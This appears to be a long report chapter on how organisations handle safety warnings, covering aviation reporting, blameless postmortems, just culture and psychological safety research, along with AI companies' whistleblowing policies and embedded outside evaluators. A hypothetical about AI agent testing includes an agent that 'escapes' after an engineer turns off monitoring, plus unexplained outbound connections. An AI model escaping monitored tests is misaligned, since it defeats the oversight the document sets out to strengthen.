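The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. The monthly number varies, from 8,846 in February 2026 to 11,992 in June, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026).

The number of reports depends on both how many incidents occur and how often people report them, so a 25-fold rise in reports does not show that flying has become 25 times as dangerous. If an airline has 1,000 hazardous incidents in a year and staff report 10 percent of them, it receives 100 reports. If incidents fall by a fifth the next year, to 800, but staff report 20 percent of them, the airline receives 160 reports, a rise of 60 percent.

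Other factors also affect the number of reports. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the drop in flying during the pandemic. Several people may report the same event, and some pilots presumably file mainly to get the receipt.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) describes another voluntary programme, in which reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The review suggests that seasonal variation, better safety and lower participation could all have contributed.

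AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA calling a 2023 surge in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". That reading is plausible, but NASA runs the programme and would naturally prefer it. Testing it would require comparing the reports with a measure that doesn't depend on people's willingness to file them, such as accidents or random inspections. A company can make the opposite mistake by rewarding managers for low numbers of reported problems, since the easiest way to lower the number is to discourage reports.

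Anonymity and immunity also don't ensure that hazards get fixed. NASA can alert the people responsible for a hazard but can't make them act. Sometimes they respond, as when an alert about a confusing taxiway at Los Angeles airport led an airport representative to promise to repaint and enlarge the "X" that marked a closed area. But in August 2026 NASA published a report from a controller who had watched a small plane cross the path of a jet approaching Teterboro, near New York. The controller begged "any entity that cares about safety" to review the approach, and added that colleagues had been "screaming about this for years". NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes, so the controller may have overstated the danger. If the report is accurate, it shows that the deaf effect can occur even in a system that treats messengers very well.

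### How Google reviews an outage

Software companies have adapted some of these ideas to their own failures. After a serious incident, Google's site-reliability engineers, who keep its services running, write a blameless postmortem, which looks for causes in systems and does not assign personal fault. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the practice to healthcare and aviation, and explains that people who expect blame will hide problems.

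Teams decide in advance which events require a review. Common triggers are lost data, an outage that users notice, an incident that takes too long to resolve, intervention by an engineer, and monitoring that failed to raise the alarm. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a review. Because the triggers are fixed, starting a review doesn't imply that somebody did something wrong.

Google's *Example Postmortem* shows the format with an invented outage. Someone finds a new Shakespeare sonnet, traffic to a Shakespeare search engine rises 88-fold, and the service goes down for 66 minutes. The review gives a minute-by-minute timeline of what the engineers saw and did. Most entries name the person who acted, but the 15:34 entry says only that the calculation for adding servers was wrong by a factor of about ten. Readers need to know about the error, but not who made it, to understand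 why the first repair failed.

The review then distinguishes the cause, a resource leak, from the trigger, a surge in traffic. Each search for a word Shakespeare had never used leaked a little of a resource the servers needed, but these searches were normally too rare for anyone to notice. When huge numbers of people searched at once for a new word in the sonnet, the servers crashed. An engineer who blamed the traffic alone would have bought more servers and left the leak in place.

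The review then lists nine follow-up tasks, each with one named owner. They include plugging the leak, testing how the servers handle such searches and practising for this kind of collapse. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) say in *Postmortem Action Items* that some tasks should limit the damage of future incidents and others should prevent them. In a later chapter with the same title as its first, Google criticises a deliberately bad example of a review, whose only preventive task was to "make humans less error-prone". A good task has an end that somebody can check, such as a new alert when more than a set share of machines goes offline.

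The example also has a section on luck, which Google uses for near misses. The engineers were lucky that a mailing list already had the text of the sonnet. This section may be the part of the review closest to a warning, because it records what would have gone wrong with slightly worse luck.

Senior engineers check the draft review, and the team then shares it as widely as is useful and stores it with reviews of past incidents. Some offices hold reading clubs to discuss old reviews. Google also tries to show staff that the people involved are treated well. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. He received two small bonuses from colleagues, and an audience of thousands, including Google's founders, applauded him. Stories about punished messengers spread easily, and this gave staff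 a story about someone who was rewarded instead. However, it was an easy case, since the outage was short and he had ended it himself.

### Where just culture draws the line

Google's reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had, which isn't always true. Under a rule called just culture, honest mistakes and reports go unpunished, but reckless or deliberate violations do not. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting in civil aviation similarly protects staff whose conduct was in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations.

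Suppose Ruth's company requires a second engineer to check the network settings before each test of its AI agent.

Priya types one wrong digit in an address, and the engineer who checks her work misses it. The agent spends ten minutes connected to a server outside the test network. Priya notices, stops the test and tells her manager. This is an honest error, so the company shouldn't punish her. It can change the settings page to reject outside addresses. Punishing Priya wouldn't stop the next engineer from mistyping an address, but it might make that engineer slower to report the mistake.

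Omar knows the rule requiring a second check and skips it anyway, so this is a deliberate violation. But everyone on his team skips the check when a deadline is close, and their manager knows it. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, proposed asking whether another person with the same training, in the same situation, might well have done the same, and here the answer is yes. If the company punishes Omar, it does so because his test was the one that went wrong. It would do better to ask the manager why the team had no time for the check, then either make time for it or drop the rule. Once staff have the time and know that the company intends to enforce the rule, someone who skips the check has a much weaker excuse.

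The FAA's waiver would probably not cover a case like Omar's, because he skipped the check deliberately. The FAA's test is easier to apply than Reason's, but it gives people whose managers tolerate a shortcut a reason not to report it. Those reports could be valuable, because a shortcut that a whole team takes is more likely to cause an accident than one person's slip.

Lena turns off the monitoring because it slows her test. The agent escapes, and she deletes the log entries and tells her manager that the test was clean. The company can discipline her both for turning off the monitoring and for hiding what happened. Her colleague Sam, who found the gap in the logs, is still protected for reporting it, even though his report gets Lena into trouble.

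The case is harder if Lena confesses before anyone notices. If the company punishes her for turning off the monitoring as severely as it would have after catching her, the next person in her position will keep quiet. A lighter penalty gives that person some reason to come forward. There still has to be some penalty, or staff could break any rule as long as they owned up afterwards.

In all these cases, somebody has to decide what the engineer intended and what was normal on the team. If Omar's manager decides, the manager has an obvious reason to call the shortcut reckless and leave out that he tolerated it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that organisations should worry more about who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct than about where it is drawn.

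### Blamelessness and accountability

Blameless reviews still hold people responsible for what happens next, which partly answers the many managers who suspect that staff will be careless if nobody is ever at fault. The engineer who wrote the faulty code doesn't get a reprimand, but someone has to fix the code, and everyone can see who that is and whether the work is finished. Google advises companies to reward engineers for completing these fixes and not only for writing reviews, because otherwise the reviews pile up and the faults remain.

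Whether a company should punish mistakes depends on how punishment changes people's behaviour. Suppose that staff at a company without blame make 100 mistakes a year and report 80, so 20 stay hidden. If the company starts punishing mistakes, staff might become more careful and make only 90, but report only 30, so 60 stay hidden. The company would have prevented 10 mistakes, but 40 more would be hidden than before. If punishment had instead cut mistakes to 50, of which staff reported 35, only 15 would have stayed hidden and punishment would have been the better policy. Punishment probably works better where people fail because they aren't trying and where others can easily see the mistake, but neither condition is typical of complicated software.

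Google says its reviews have led to fewer outages. Its main example is a fault that caused an automated process to erase the disks of a whole class of machines around the world. A similar incident happened three years later, but Google says the follow-up tasks from the first review had greatly reduced the damage. Google is describing its own practice here, and it offers no comparison with a similar company that assigned blame.

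The objection is stronger when it concerns executives. Google gives the example of a vice-president who says after an outage that someone must have known beforehand, and asks, "why didn't you listen to that person?" It recommends that an engineer steer the conversation towards whether there were warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. That is a sensible way to calm a meeting, but the vice-president's question is also a good one. If an employee gave a clear warning and a particular executive rejected it, a review that mentions only "warning signs" leaves out the employee and protects the person with the most power.

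A company can avoid this without using the review to assign blame. The review can record when the warning arrived, what it said, which role received it, what that person knew and what they decided. Readers can then judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time. If the same executive rejects three good warnings in a row, the board can treat that as a performance issue, outside the review.

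### Better teams that report more errors

Rules protect staff only if staff trust them, so psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to speak up, also matters. This is different from being comfortable or getting along, and members of such a team may argue a lot because they risk little by disagreeing.

Amy Edmondson, who also studied the beliefs that discourage employees from speaking up, came across the idea while studying eight hospital units. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared the units using a survey of how well each team worked and a count of drug errors. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better-rated nurse managers and working relationships had more detected errors.

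Edmondson thought good teams were probably just more willing to talk about their mistakes, although they might really have made more. A second researcher, who didn't know the error counts or the survey results, visited the units and interviewed staff. The units he found more open tended to have more detected errors. In the less open units, nurses expected trouble if they admitted a mistake.

The study shows why counts of reported errors are a poor way to compare teams, for the same reason they are a poor way to compare years of flying. But it covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors had really occurred, so it can show that the open units knew about more of their errors, but not that they were safer.

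Edmondson tested the idea more directly in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She measured psychological safety by asking members how far they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams that felt safer performed better and did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Her results suggested that safety improves performance mainly by encouraging this behaviour.

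A later review, *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (Frazier et al., 2017), pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety went along with more information sharing, more learning and better performance. *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough* (Sanner and Bunderson, 2015) found that the link with learning and performance was stronger in work that relies heavily on knowledge, which is encouraging for technology companies. However, most of the underlying studies are surveys, and a team could also feel safe because it is doing well.

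### A trial with a thousand teams

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports an experiment on whether a company can create psychological safety. The researchers introduced a change for some teams but not others at the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz division. The study covered about 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees in more than 65 countries.

The researchers randomly divided the teams into three groups. Managers in two groups received emails asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member for six weeks in the autumn of 2021. A one-page guide told managers in one of these groups to ask what mattered to the person, such as career hopes or work-life balance, and those in the other to ask what was getting in the way of the person's work. Managers in the third group heard only that the company was studying its meeting habits.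 The researchers compared the company's regular staff surveys from before and after.

Teams whose managers were emailed advice to ask about personal needs scored 1.82 points higher on psychological safety, a rise of 2.2 percent. Advice to ask about obstacles to work had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The 2.2 percent rise is small, but so was the cost. Some managers may have ignored the emails, so the effect on teams whose managers followed the advice could be larger than this average.

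Asking about personal needs helped most in teams that felt least safe at the start. In their 2025 revision of the paper, Castro and colleagues conclude that asking about tasks works only where psychological safety is already moderate. So a manager whose team is afraid of him probably shouldn't begin by asking what is going wrong with the project, even though he most needs to know that. In the same revision, the researchers also report larger effects for junior leaders and majority-male teams.

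The trial measured how safe people said they felt, not how many warnings they gave, and people who feel slightly safer might still keep quiet about a serious problem. Castro and colleagues also found no effect on whether employees felt able to speak their minds in the organisation as a whole. After six weeks of such meetings, Ruth might trust her own manager more but be no more willing to write to the vice-president. The emails came from the company's leaders, who were already promoting psychological safety, so such emails might have less effect at a company whose leaders don't care about it.

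### Westrum's cultures and the DORA surveys

Ron Westrum tries to describe this wider setting with three types of organisation, which shoot, neglect or train their messengers. In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), he argues that leaders show staff what matters by what they reward and punish, and that staff adjust what they pass on to match. In a pathological organisation, leaders care about their own power, so people use information as a weapon. In a bureaucratic one, leaders care about rules and departmental territory, and bad news has to go through the proper channels. In a generative one, leaders care about the mission and want information wherever it comes from.

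Westrum also lists six ways in which organisations respond when something doesn't fit the plan:

| Response | What a company might do with Ruth's warning |
|---|---|
| Suppression | Punish her |
| Encapsulation | Keep her away from people who might listen |
| Public relations | Explain that the eleven connections are less important than they look |
| Local fix | Redirect the alerts to a mailbox that someone reads |
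| Global fix | Check every other test for unread alerts |
| Inquiry | Find out why nobody noticed for six weeks |

A company that chooses the local fix has treated Ruth well and solved the problem she found, but it may still have another unread mailbox elsewhere.

Westrum developed his types mainly from work on accidents and safety. DORA, the research programme on software teams, turned them into survey questions. One asks people whether they agree that their organisation doesn't punish those who bring bad news. DORA has repeatedly found that teams with generative cultures do better, and its 2023 report put their organisational performance 30 percent higher.

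These surveys have reached tens of thousands of people at many kinds of companies, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one firm. They are much weaker evidence that treating messengers well improves performance. The same people rate both the culture and the results, so someone who likes her job may rate both highly. Success may also make managers more relaxed about bad news. Because people choose whether to answer, companies that already care about these questions may be over-represented.

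The surveys also miss the people who matter most here, those who lost their jobs over a warning, so a team that has pushed out its only critic could score quite well. The messenger question is one of several that make up the culture score, and DORA's measures of success include how quickly and reliably a team delivers software. A team could do well on all of these measures while shipping a product that harms people outside the company.

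### From outages to launches

Many technology companies already hold blameless reviews, but there is reason to doubt that these also take care of warnings about new products. After an outage, nobody disputes that something went wrong, everyone wants the service back, and engineers can usually find the cause in their own systems. A warning before a launch concerns something that hasn't happened and may never happen. People may sincerely disagree with it, and those responsible for the release date would lose money or credit by acting on it.

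Nearly all of Google's triggers for a review are events that have already happened. Ruth's unread mailbox might count as a monitoring failure, and she could ask for a review even if it didn't. The review would probably explain well how the alerts came to go to the wrong person. Google praises its model review because the team circulated it less than a week after the incident ended. On that schedule, Ruth's company would have its answer a few days before the release, but only if it started at once. The review still wouldn't settle whether to stop the tests in the meantime, which is what she asked for.

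Assuming good faith also works differently when someone raises a concern before a launch. Engineers reviewing a past outage can agree that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew and move on to the repairs. Before a launch, someone has to tell an executive that his current decision is wrong. Even if she is polite, she is challenging him, and the studies of managers' ratings suggest that this is when speaking up becomes risky.

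Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, observe that traditional incident response concentrates on fixing what broke, and ask what to do about a major outage in which no single component fails. They describe how Google is borrowing methods from safety engineering to anticipate incidents. This moves reviews closer to the time when a warning is useful, but it doesn't determine who can delay a product when a hazard is found.

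One detail in the Shakespeare example comes closer to doing so. Its follow-up tasks include freezing changes to the service for about a month, because the outage had used up its "error budget", the amount of failure that a team agrees in advance to tolerate. The task's owner has to impose the freeze or seek an exception. No engineer has to persuade a reluctant executive that the service is too fragile to change, because the team agreed on the rule before anyone knew whose project it would delay. An AI company could agree on similar rules for its tests, such as stopping whenever nobody is watching the traffic. Ruth would then report that a condition for the test no longer held, and her manager would have to ask permission to continue. But a company can write such rules only for dangers it has already thought of, so an engineer who notices a new one still has to make the case herself.

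## Internal reporting channels at AI and technology companies

If Ruth's manager weakens her warning again, she needs a way to report the risk without going through him. Large companies usually offer one, such as a hotline, a web form or a compliance office, which checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. These channels help her only if her report doesn't go back to him.

### How OpenAI handles a report

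OpenAI publishes its rules for reporting concerns, so outsiders can see how a report would be handled. Its Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), covers everyone who works for the company or provides services to it, including interns and contractors. Where EU law requires it, the policy also protects former employees, job applicants and suppliers.

OpenAI's revised policy on raising concerns distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The earlier version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), described AI safety reports as reports of violations. The revision therefore seems to make more room for reports of emerging risks, which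 often involve no violation.

| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where staff should go | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Normal discussion at work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who handles it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
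| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| First reply | Within two business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A message when the review ends |
| Check for retaliation | Possible for some concerns, 30 to 45 days after the case closes | None specified |

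Ruth's unread mailbox would count as a safety concern, because OpenAI lists weak monitoring as an example. The column for safety concerns has no deadlines, though, and she has only nine days before the release. She could call it misconduct, since the test plan requires someone to watch the traffic. But OpenAI counts a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional, and nobody meant to leave the mailbox unread.

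OpenAI says it uses the lighter procedure because people who disagree about a risk may all be acting honestly, and a formal investigation could turn a technical argument into a search for someone to blame. It also says that judging such concerns takes a lot of context, which colleagues on the project are more likely to have.

Compliance's review would probably work well if Ruth's manager had hidden the eleven connections from the vice-president. Compliance would discover that he had decided without the facts and could give them to him. The review would help much less if he had read her whole message and carried on anyway. Compliance could then close the case even if he had chosen badly, because the right person had made the decision with enough information. The review is therefore better suited to warnings that don't fully reach the decision-maker than to the deaf effect.

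The check for retaliation may also come too early. A manager who resents an engineer's report can wait to punish her until her next annual rating, or leave her off a later project. The company could instead compare her next two ratings with her earlier ones. OpenAI's definition of retaliation reasonably excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager who wanted to punish her would describe his actions the same way.

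### Who reads the report

A manager responsible for a release date shouldn't decide whether a complaint about the release has merit. If he finds that it does, he has to admit a mistake and miss his date. He also learns who complained, and because he writes her performance rating, he could use it to retaliate.

Company lawyers have a less obvious conflict of interest. Their client is the company, so they have to protect its interests when these differ from the employee's. The two often align, because the company is better off fixing a fault before it hurts someone. But a report may also be evidence against the company in a lawsuit, or it may accuse the executives who instruct the lawyers, and the lawyers then have reasons to keep the matter quiet. If the employee later sues over retaliation, the legal department that took her report may help defend the company against her, and it may withhold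 its discussions of the report by claiming legal privilege.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports and campaigns for insiders at AI companies, raised this problem with OpenAI after reading its 2024 policy. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. In the new version, Compliance runs the Integrity Line and tracks each report. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomes the change and counts eight of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met, but finds it unclear how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. OpenAI (2026) still lists Legal among the teams that handle reports of violations.

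Moving a channel to another department doesn't help much if the same executive controls both budgets, so the obvious alternative is the board. OpenAI's Compliance team can take a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found no way for employees to go there themselves or to appeal the outcome. If Compliance misjudges an employee's report, the employee has no further steps to take inside the company.

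In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities in its models, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to tell a designated officer that the company was breaking those rules. It also said it would set up a way to take reports about that officer's own conduct to a board member.

A company could apply the same idea to every executive. AIWI says California law now requires this for senior leaders. But boards meet only occasionally, and few directors could interpret eleven lines in a network log. A board that wanted to hear from engineers would need its own technical adviser and someone with the power to pause a test between meetings.

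### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and promises not to tell, so the reporter depends on the recipient's discretion. An anonymous report hides the reporter's identity even from the recipient, and whether she stays anonymous depends on the technology and on what she writes.

OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line. Staff can also exchange messages with investigators through the line without giving their names, which lets investigators ask questions about a report that would otherwise be easy to drop.

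Even if a report can't be traced, people may still guess who wrote it. Suppose Ruth's company has 3,000 employees, and she anonymously reports that nobody reads the alerts from the release tests and that the logs show eleven unexplained connections. Only 60 people work on those tests, 12 of them can open the logs, and access records show that three did so this month. Two of those three designed the tests and would be reporting their own mistake. Her manager can therefore be fairly sure who wrote the report, and if he guesses wrong, he may punish someone who never reported anything.

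Ruth could make herself harder to identify by leaving out the eleven connections and writing only that monitoring has gaps. But the fault would then be harder to find, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report of misconduct. Specialists therefore often have to choose between staying anonymous and giving enough detail for the report to be useful.

The recipient can make this choice easier. A compliance officer who forwards Ruth's message to her manager reveals that she raised the problem. If the officer instead orders a check of where the alerts from every test go, the officer will find the unread mailbox and any others like it without having to tell anyone what prompted the check.

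In the European Union, OpenAI promises not to reveal information from which anyone could "directly or indirectly" deduce a reporter's identity, unless the reporter agrees or the law requires it. This would seem to cover Ruth's eleven connections as well as her name. AIWI notes that the promise appears only in the policy's EU appendix. Staff elsewhere have a general assurance that OpenAI shares information only with those who need it, so they can't tell whether it would protect a revealing detail as carefully as a name.

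*Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes separate answers for companies that accept anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection, those that have such protection, and those that also keep named reports confidential. A company that tells staff only that they can report anonymously may therefore be offering them very little protection.

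Anonymity also has drawbacks for the person reporting. Nobody can thank her or put her in charge of fixing the problem. If her performance rating drops, her manager can say he didn't know she made the report, and she may struggle to prove otherwise.

### Answers that staff can deny

A company can also protect people by deliberately adding errors to its records. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), an experiment using telephone surveys of workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of the "no" answers to sensitive questions as "yes". A worker whose file showed a complaint could then plausibly say the computer had put it there.

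An invented example shows why the answers are still useful. A company asks 100 engineers whether a manager has told them to leave a safety problem out of a report. Ten say yes. The computer changes one in five of the other 90 answers to yes, so the company sees 28. It knows how many errors it added on average, and can work backwards:

true share = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

With a recorded share of 0.28, this gives 0.10, the true share of engineers who complained. But only ten of the 28 engineers with a recorded yes complained, so a manager who picked one of them to punish would more likely than not pick someone who had not complained about him.

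In the experiment, reports of physical harassment rose by 290 percent and reports of sexual harassment by 271 percent, compared with asking workers directly. Fewer than 2 percent of workers had reported either when asked directly. Reports of threatening behaviour, which were more common to begin with, rose by 45 percent. The researchers estimated workers' true answers by correcting for the errors they had added, and these figures are based on those estimates. Neither leaving workers' teams out of the records nor having interviewers spend time building rapport significantly increased reporting.

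This small change in the survey had a large effect. It lowers a worker's estimate of the chance that she will be punished for speaking up, even if she doesn't trust her manager. There was no independent record of the harassment to check the answers against, so some of the extra complaints could have been mistaken. It is also unclear whether engineers at an AI company would respond as strongly, since they may have less to fear from their supervisors.

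The method works badly for small groups. In this example, chance would typically throw the estimate off by about two percentage points with 1,000 engineers, but by about 18 with ten. The method also can't convey a specific warning like Ruth's. The answers can show that some engineers feel pressure to hide problems, but not that a particular mailbox is unread. A company could use such a survey to find out which departments suppress warnings, but it would still need another channel for the warnings themselves.

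### What other companies publish

AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, compares six companies in *AI Companies*. All six have disclosed that they have a policy, but only OpenAI has published its policy in full, which it did after an outcry over contract terms that restricted what former staff could say about the company. None publishes results, such as how many reports it received or what share of the staff who made them later left. The table combines AIWI's findings, which date from January 2026 or earlier, with the companies' general codes of conduct.

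| Company | Full whistleblowing policy public? | Other published rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | An introduction to the policy |
| Anthropic | No | A policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | No | Google's general code of conduct |
| Meta | No | A general code of conduct |
| xAI | No | AIWI lists only an acknowledgement that a policy exists |
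| Microsoft | Not in AIWI's comparison | A general code of conduct |

Mistral, a French AI developer and the sixth company in AIWI's comparison, hasn't made its full policy public either. Google, Meta and Microsoft forbid retaliation in their codes of conduct and tell staff where to report misconduct. These codes cover matters such as bribery and harassment across very large workforces, so they may contain little about what would happen to a researcher's report of an odd safety test result.

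*Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) sets out companies' own survey answers. OpenAI linked to its policy, while other companies said they had policies but kept them private.

AIWI grades companies only on openness, not on how good their policies are, how they apply them or whether past reporters suffered for using them. A company could score well by publishing a weak policy, or by publishing figures that show many of its whistleblowers faced retaliation. An unpublished policy might be excellent, but outsiders can't know. AIWI's ranking therefore doesn't show which of these companies would best treat an engineer who reports a concern.

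Companies that publish their reporting policies give up some freedom, because critics can compare what they promised with what they did. AIWI argues that they lose nothing, because reporting procedures contain no trade secrets. Publication can also benefit staff, as OpenAI's revision of its 2024 policy shows. AIWI could point out specific gaps because it was able to read the policy, although OpenAI says it had begun the revision before it saw AIWI's comments.

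Publishing results is also practical. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics about their whistleblowing cases. As with aviation reports, a low number may just mean that staff don't trust the channel.

### Whether staff trust the channels, and whether they work

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff at the leading AI companies. It says that a large share didn't know about their employer's reporting system or didn't understand it, but gives no figure. One person who answered its anonymous survey didn't know the procedures well and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken a whistleblowing course.

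People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a group like AIWI, so these answers don't show how common distrust is. They do match what Milliken and colleagues found in interviews, where people also worried more about their reputations than about dismissal. A company could easily fix the problem in the training example by teaching everyone how to report, so that the training doesn't reveal who might be planning to.

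AIWI also warns that internal reporting can be dangerous, citing research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under American federal laws. That figure alone does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most people who report a problem start inside the company. If nine in ten did, they would make up 90 percent of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people used each route and came to no harm.

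Stubben and Welch's study of nearly two million internal reports is still the best evidence that reporting channels are worth having. Firms whose systems received more reports faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines. AIWI uses this to argue that better policies are good for companies, but that goes further than the study, which measured the number of reports and not the quality of the policy. If good management explains both the extra reports and the fewer lawsuits, a firm that set up a hotline without improving its management would gain little.

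The study is also less informative about emerging risks, because fines and lawsuits usually follow a broken law or measurable harm. A company could ignore every warning about an untested danger for years without being fined or sued, until the danger caused harm.

### Evaluators inside the company

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic let outside safety researchers work in their offices, which gave some AI staff another possible route for raising concerns. The researchers' main job is to test models and safeguards, but they also talk to employees and understand the technology, and no manager at the company rates their performance.

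Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR laptops, office space and internal tools like those its own risk teams use. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

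In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. On 16 November the company announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. The agreements differ most on the terms that matter to an employee who wants to raise a warning.

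| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may talk to the evaluators? | Staff in general, as they would to a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, and others once OpenAI knows about it |
| What may the company keep back? | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Material that is technically hard to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
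| Can the evaluators publish what they find? | Yes, without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Yes, after redactions, with an extra condition for what employees tell them |
| Can they describe the limits on their work? | Yes, including whether they think redactions were justified | Yes |

Under Anthropic's terms, Ruth could walk over to the evaluators and tell them about the mailbox. They could look at the logs themselves, ask why nobody had read the alerts, and publish what they found. She wouldn't need her manager's permission, though she would still be at risk if he saw her at their desks.

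If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the company's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). An unapproved engineer who wanted to keep her name from the company would therefore have to go elsewhere. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

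*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let the team publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. This guards against publishing office gossip as fact. But OpenAI could learn from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked, and in a small team it may be obvious who. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. The safest use of Ruth's tip would be as a hint about where to look, so that the evaluators could find the unread mailbox themselves and report it without mentioning her.

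The other agreements at OpenAI seem to offer staff even less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often choosing which staff the assessors can meet. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement supports the point about its own team. An employer that chooses whom assessors interview probably won't hide every problem, since approved staff may be quite frank. But it is still likely to leave out someone like Ruth, who found her mailbox by chance, because nobody would think to put her on the list.

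OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator who works at several AI companies could carry one company's secrets to another, even by accident. Anthropic also withholds its model architectures, but it does so by naming subjects that staff mustn't discuss, which leaves everyone free to raise anything else. OpenAI's list of approved people restricts every subject, including ones with no commercial value.

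An evaluator can't replace a hotline at either company. METR and Apollo have agreed to study models, but not to investigate staff complaints or protect the people who make them. They can't stop a test or reverse a bad rating. In OpenAI's earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, sent only one researcher each. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, which would have made private conversations difficult.

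Employees also have to believe that talking to evaluators is safe. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after they had contact with an outside researcher, for reasons the two sides dispute. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, says in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, that colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Korbak has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the clear rules he wants on how staff may talk to auditors would help both sides. A company could list the off-limits subjects on one page and say that any employee may discuss the rest with an evaluator without telling a manager.

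## Confidentiality rules and disputed dismissals

Nearly everything an AI researcher might warn about is confidential. Ruth's warning includes eleven lines from an internal log and reveals an unreleased product and a gap in its testing. If she describes these to anyone outside the company, she will probably be breaking her contract, and the company can dismiss her for that without mentioning the unread mailbox.

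When a company dismisses an employee who warned of a risk, saying she broke confidentiality rules, the dismissal could be fair. Companies have secrets worth protecting, and finding a hazard doesn't entitle an employee to share them with anyone she likes. But the alleged breach could also be a pretext for punishing her for the warning. Outsiders struggle to tell which it is, partly because the evidence is often confidential too.

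### How secrecy silences a messenger

| Restriction | Why a company might want it | How it could silence Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing confidential information | Rivals could copy its methods | She can't show an outsider the log |
| Non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company | It wants to part from someone without a public quarrel | She can't say that she left because she thought the tests unsafe |
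| Power to cancel or withhold equity | It wants to keep staff and deter theft | She could lose a share in the company that she has already earned |
| Rules on handling information | It wants to prevent leaks and trace those that happen | She could break a rule by using the wrong app, even if she reveals no secret |

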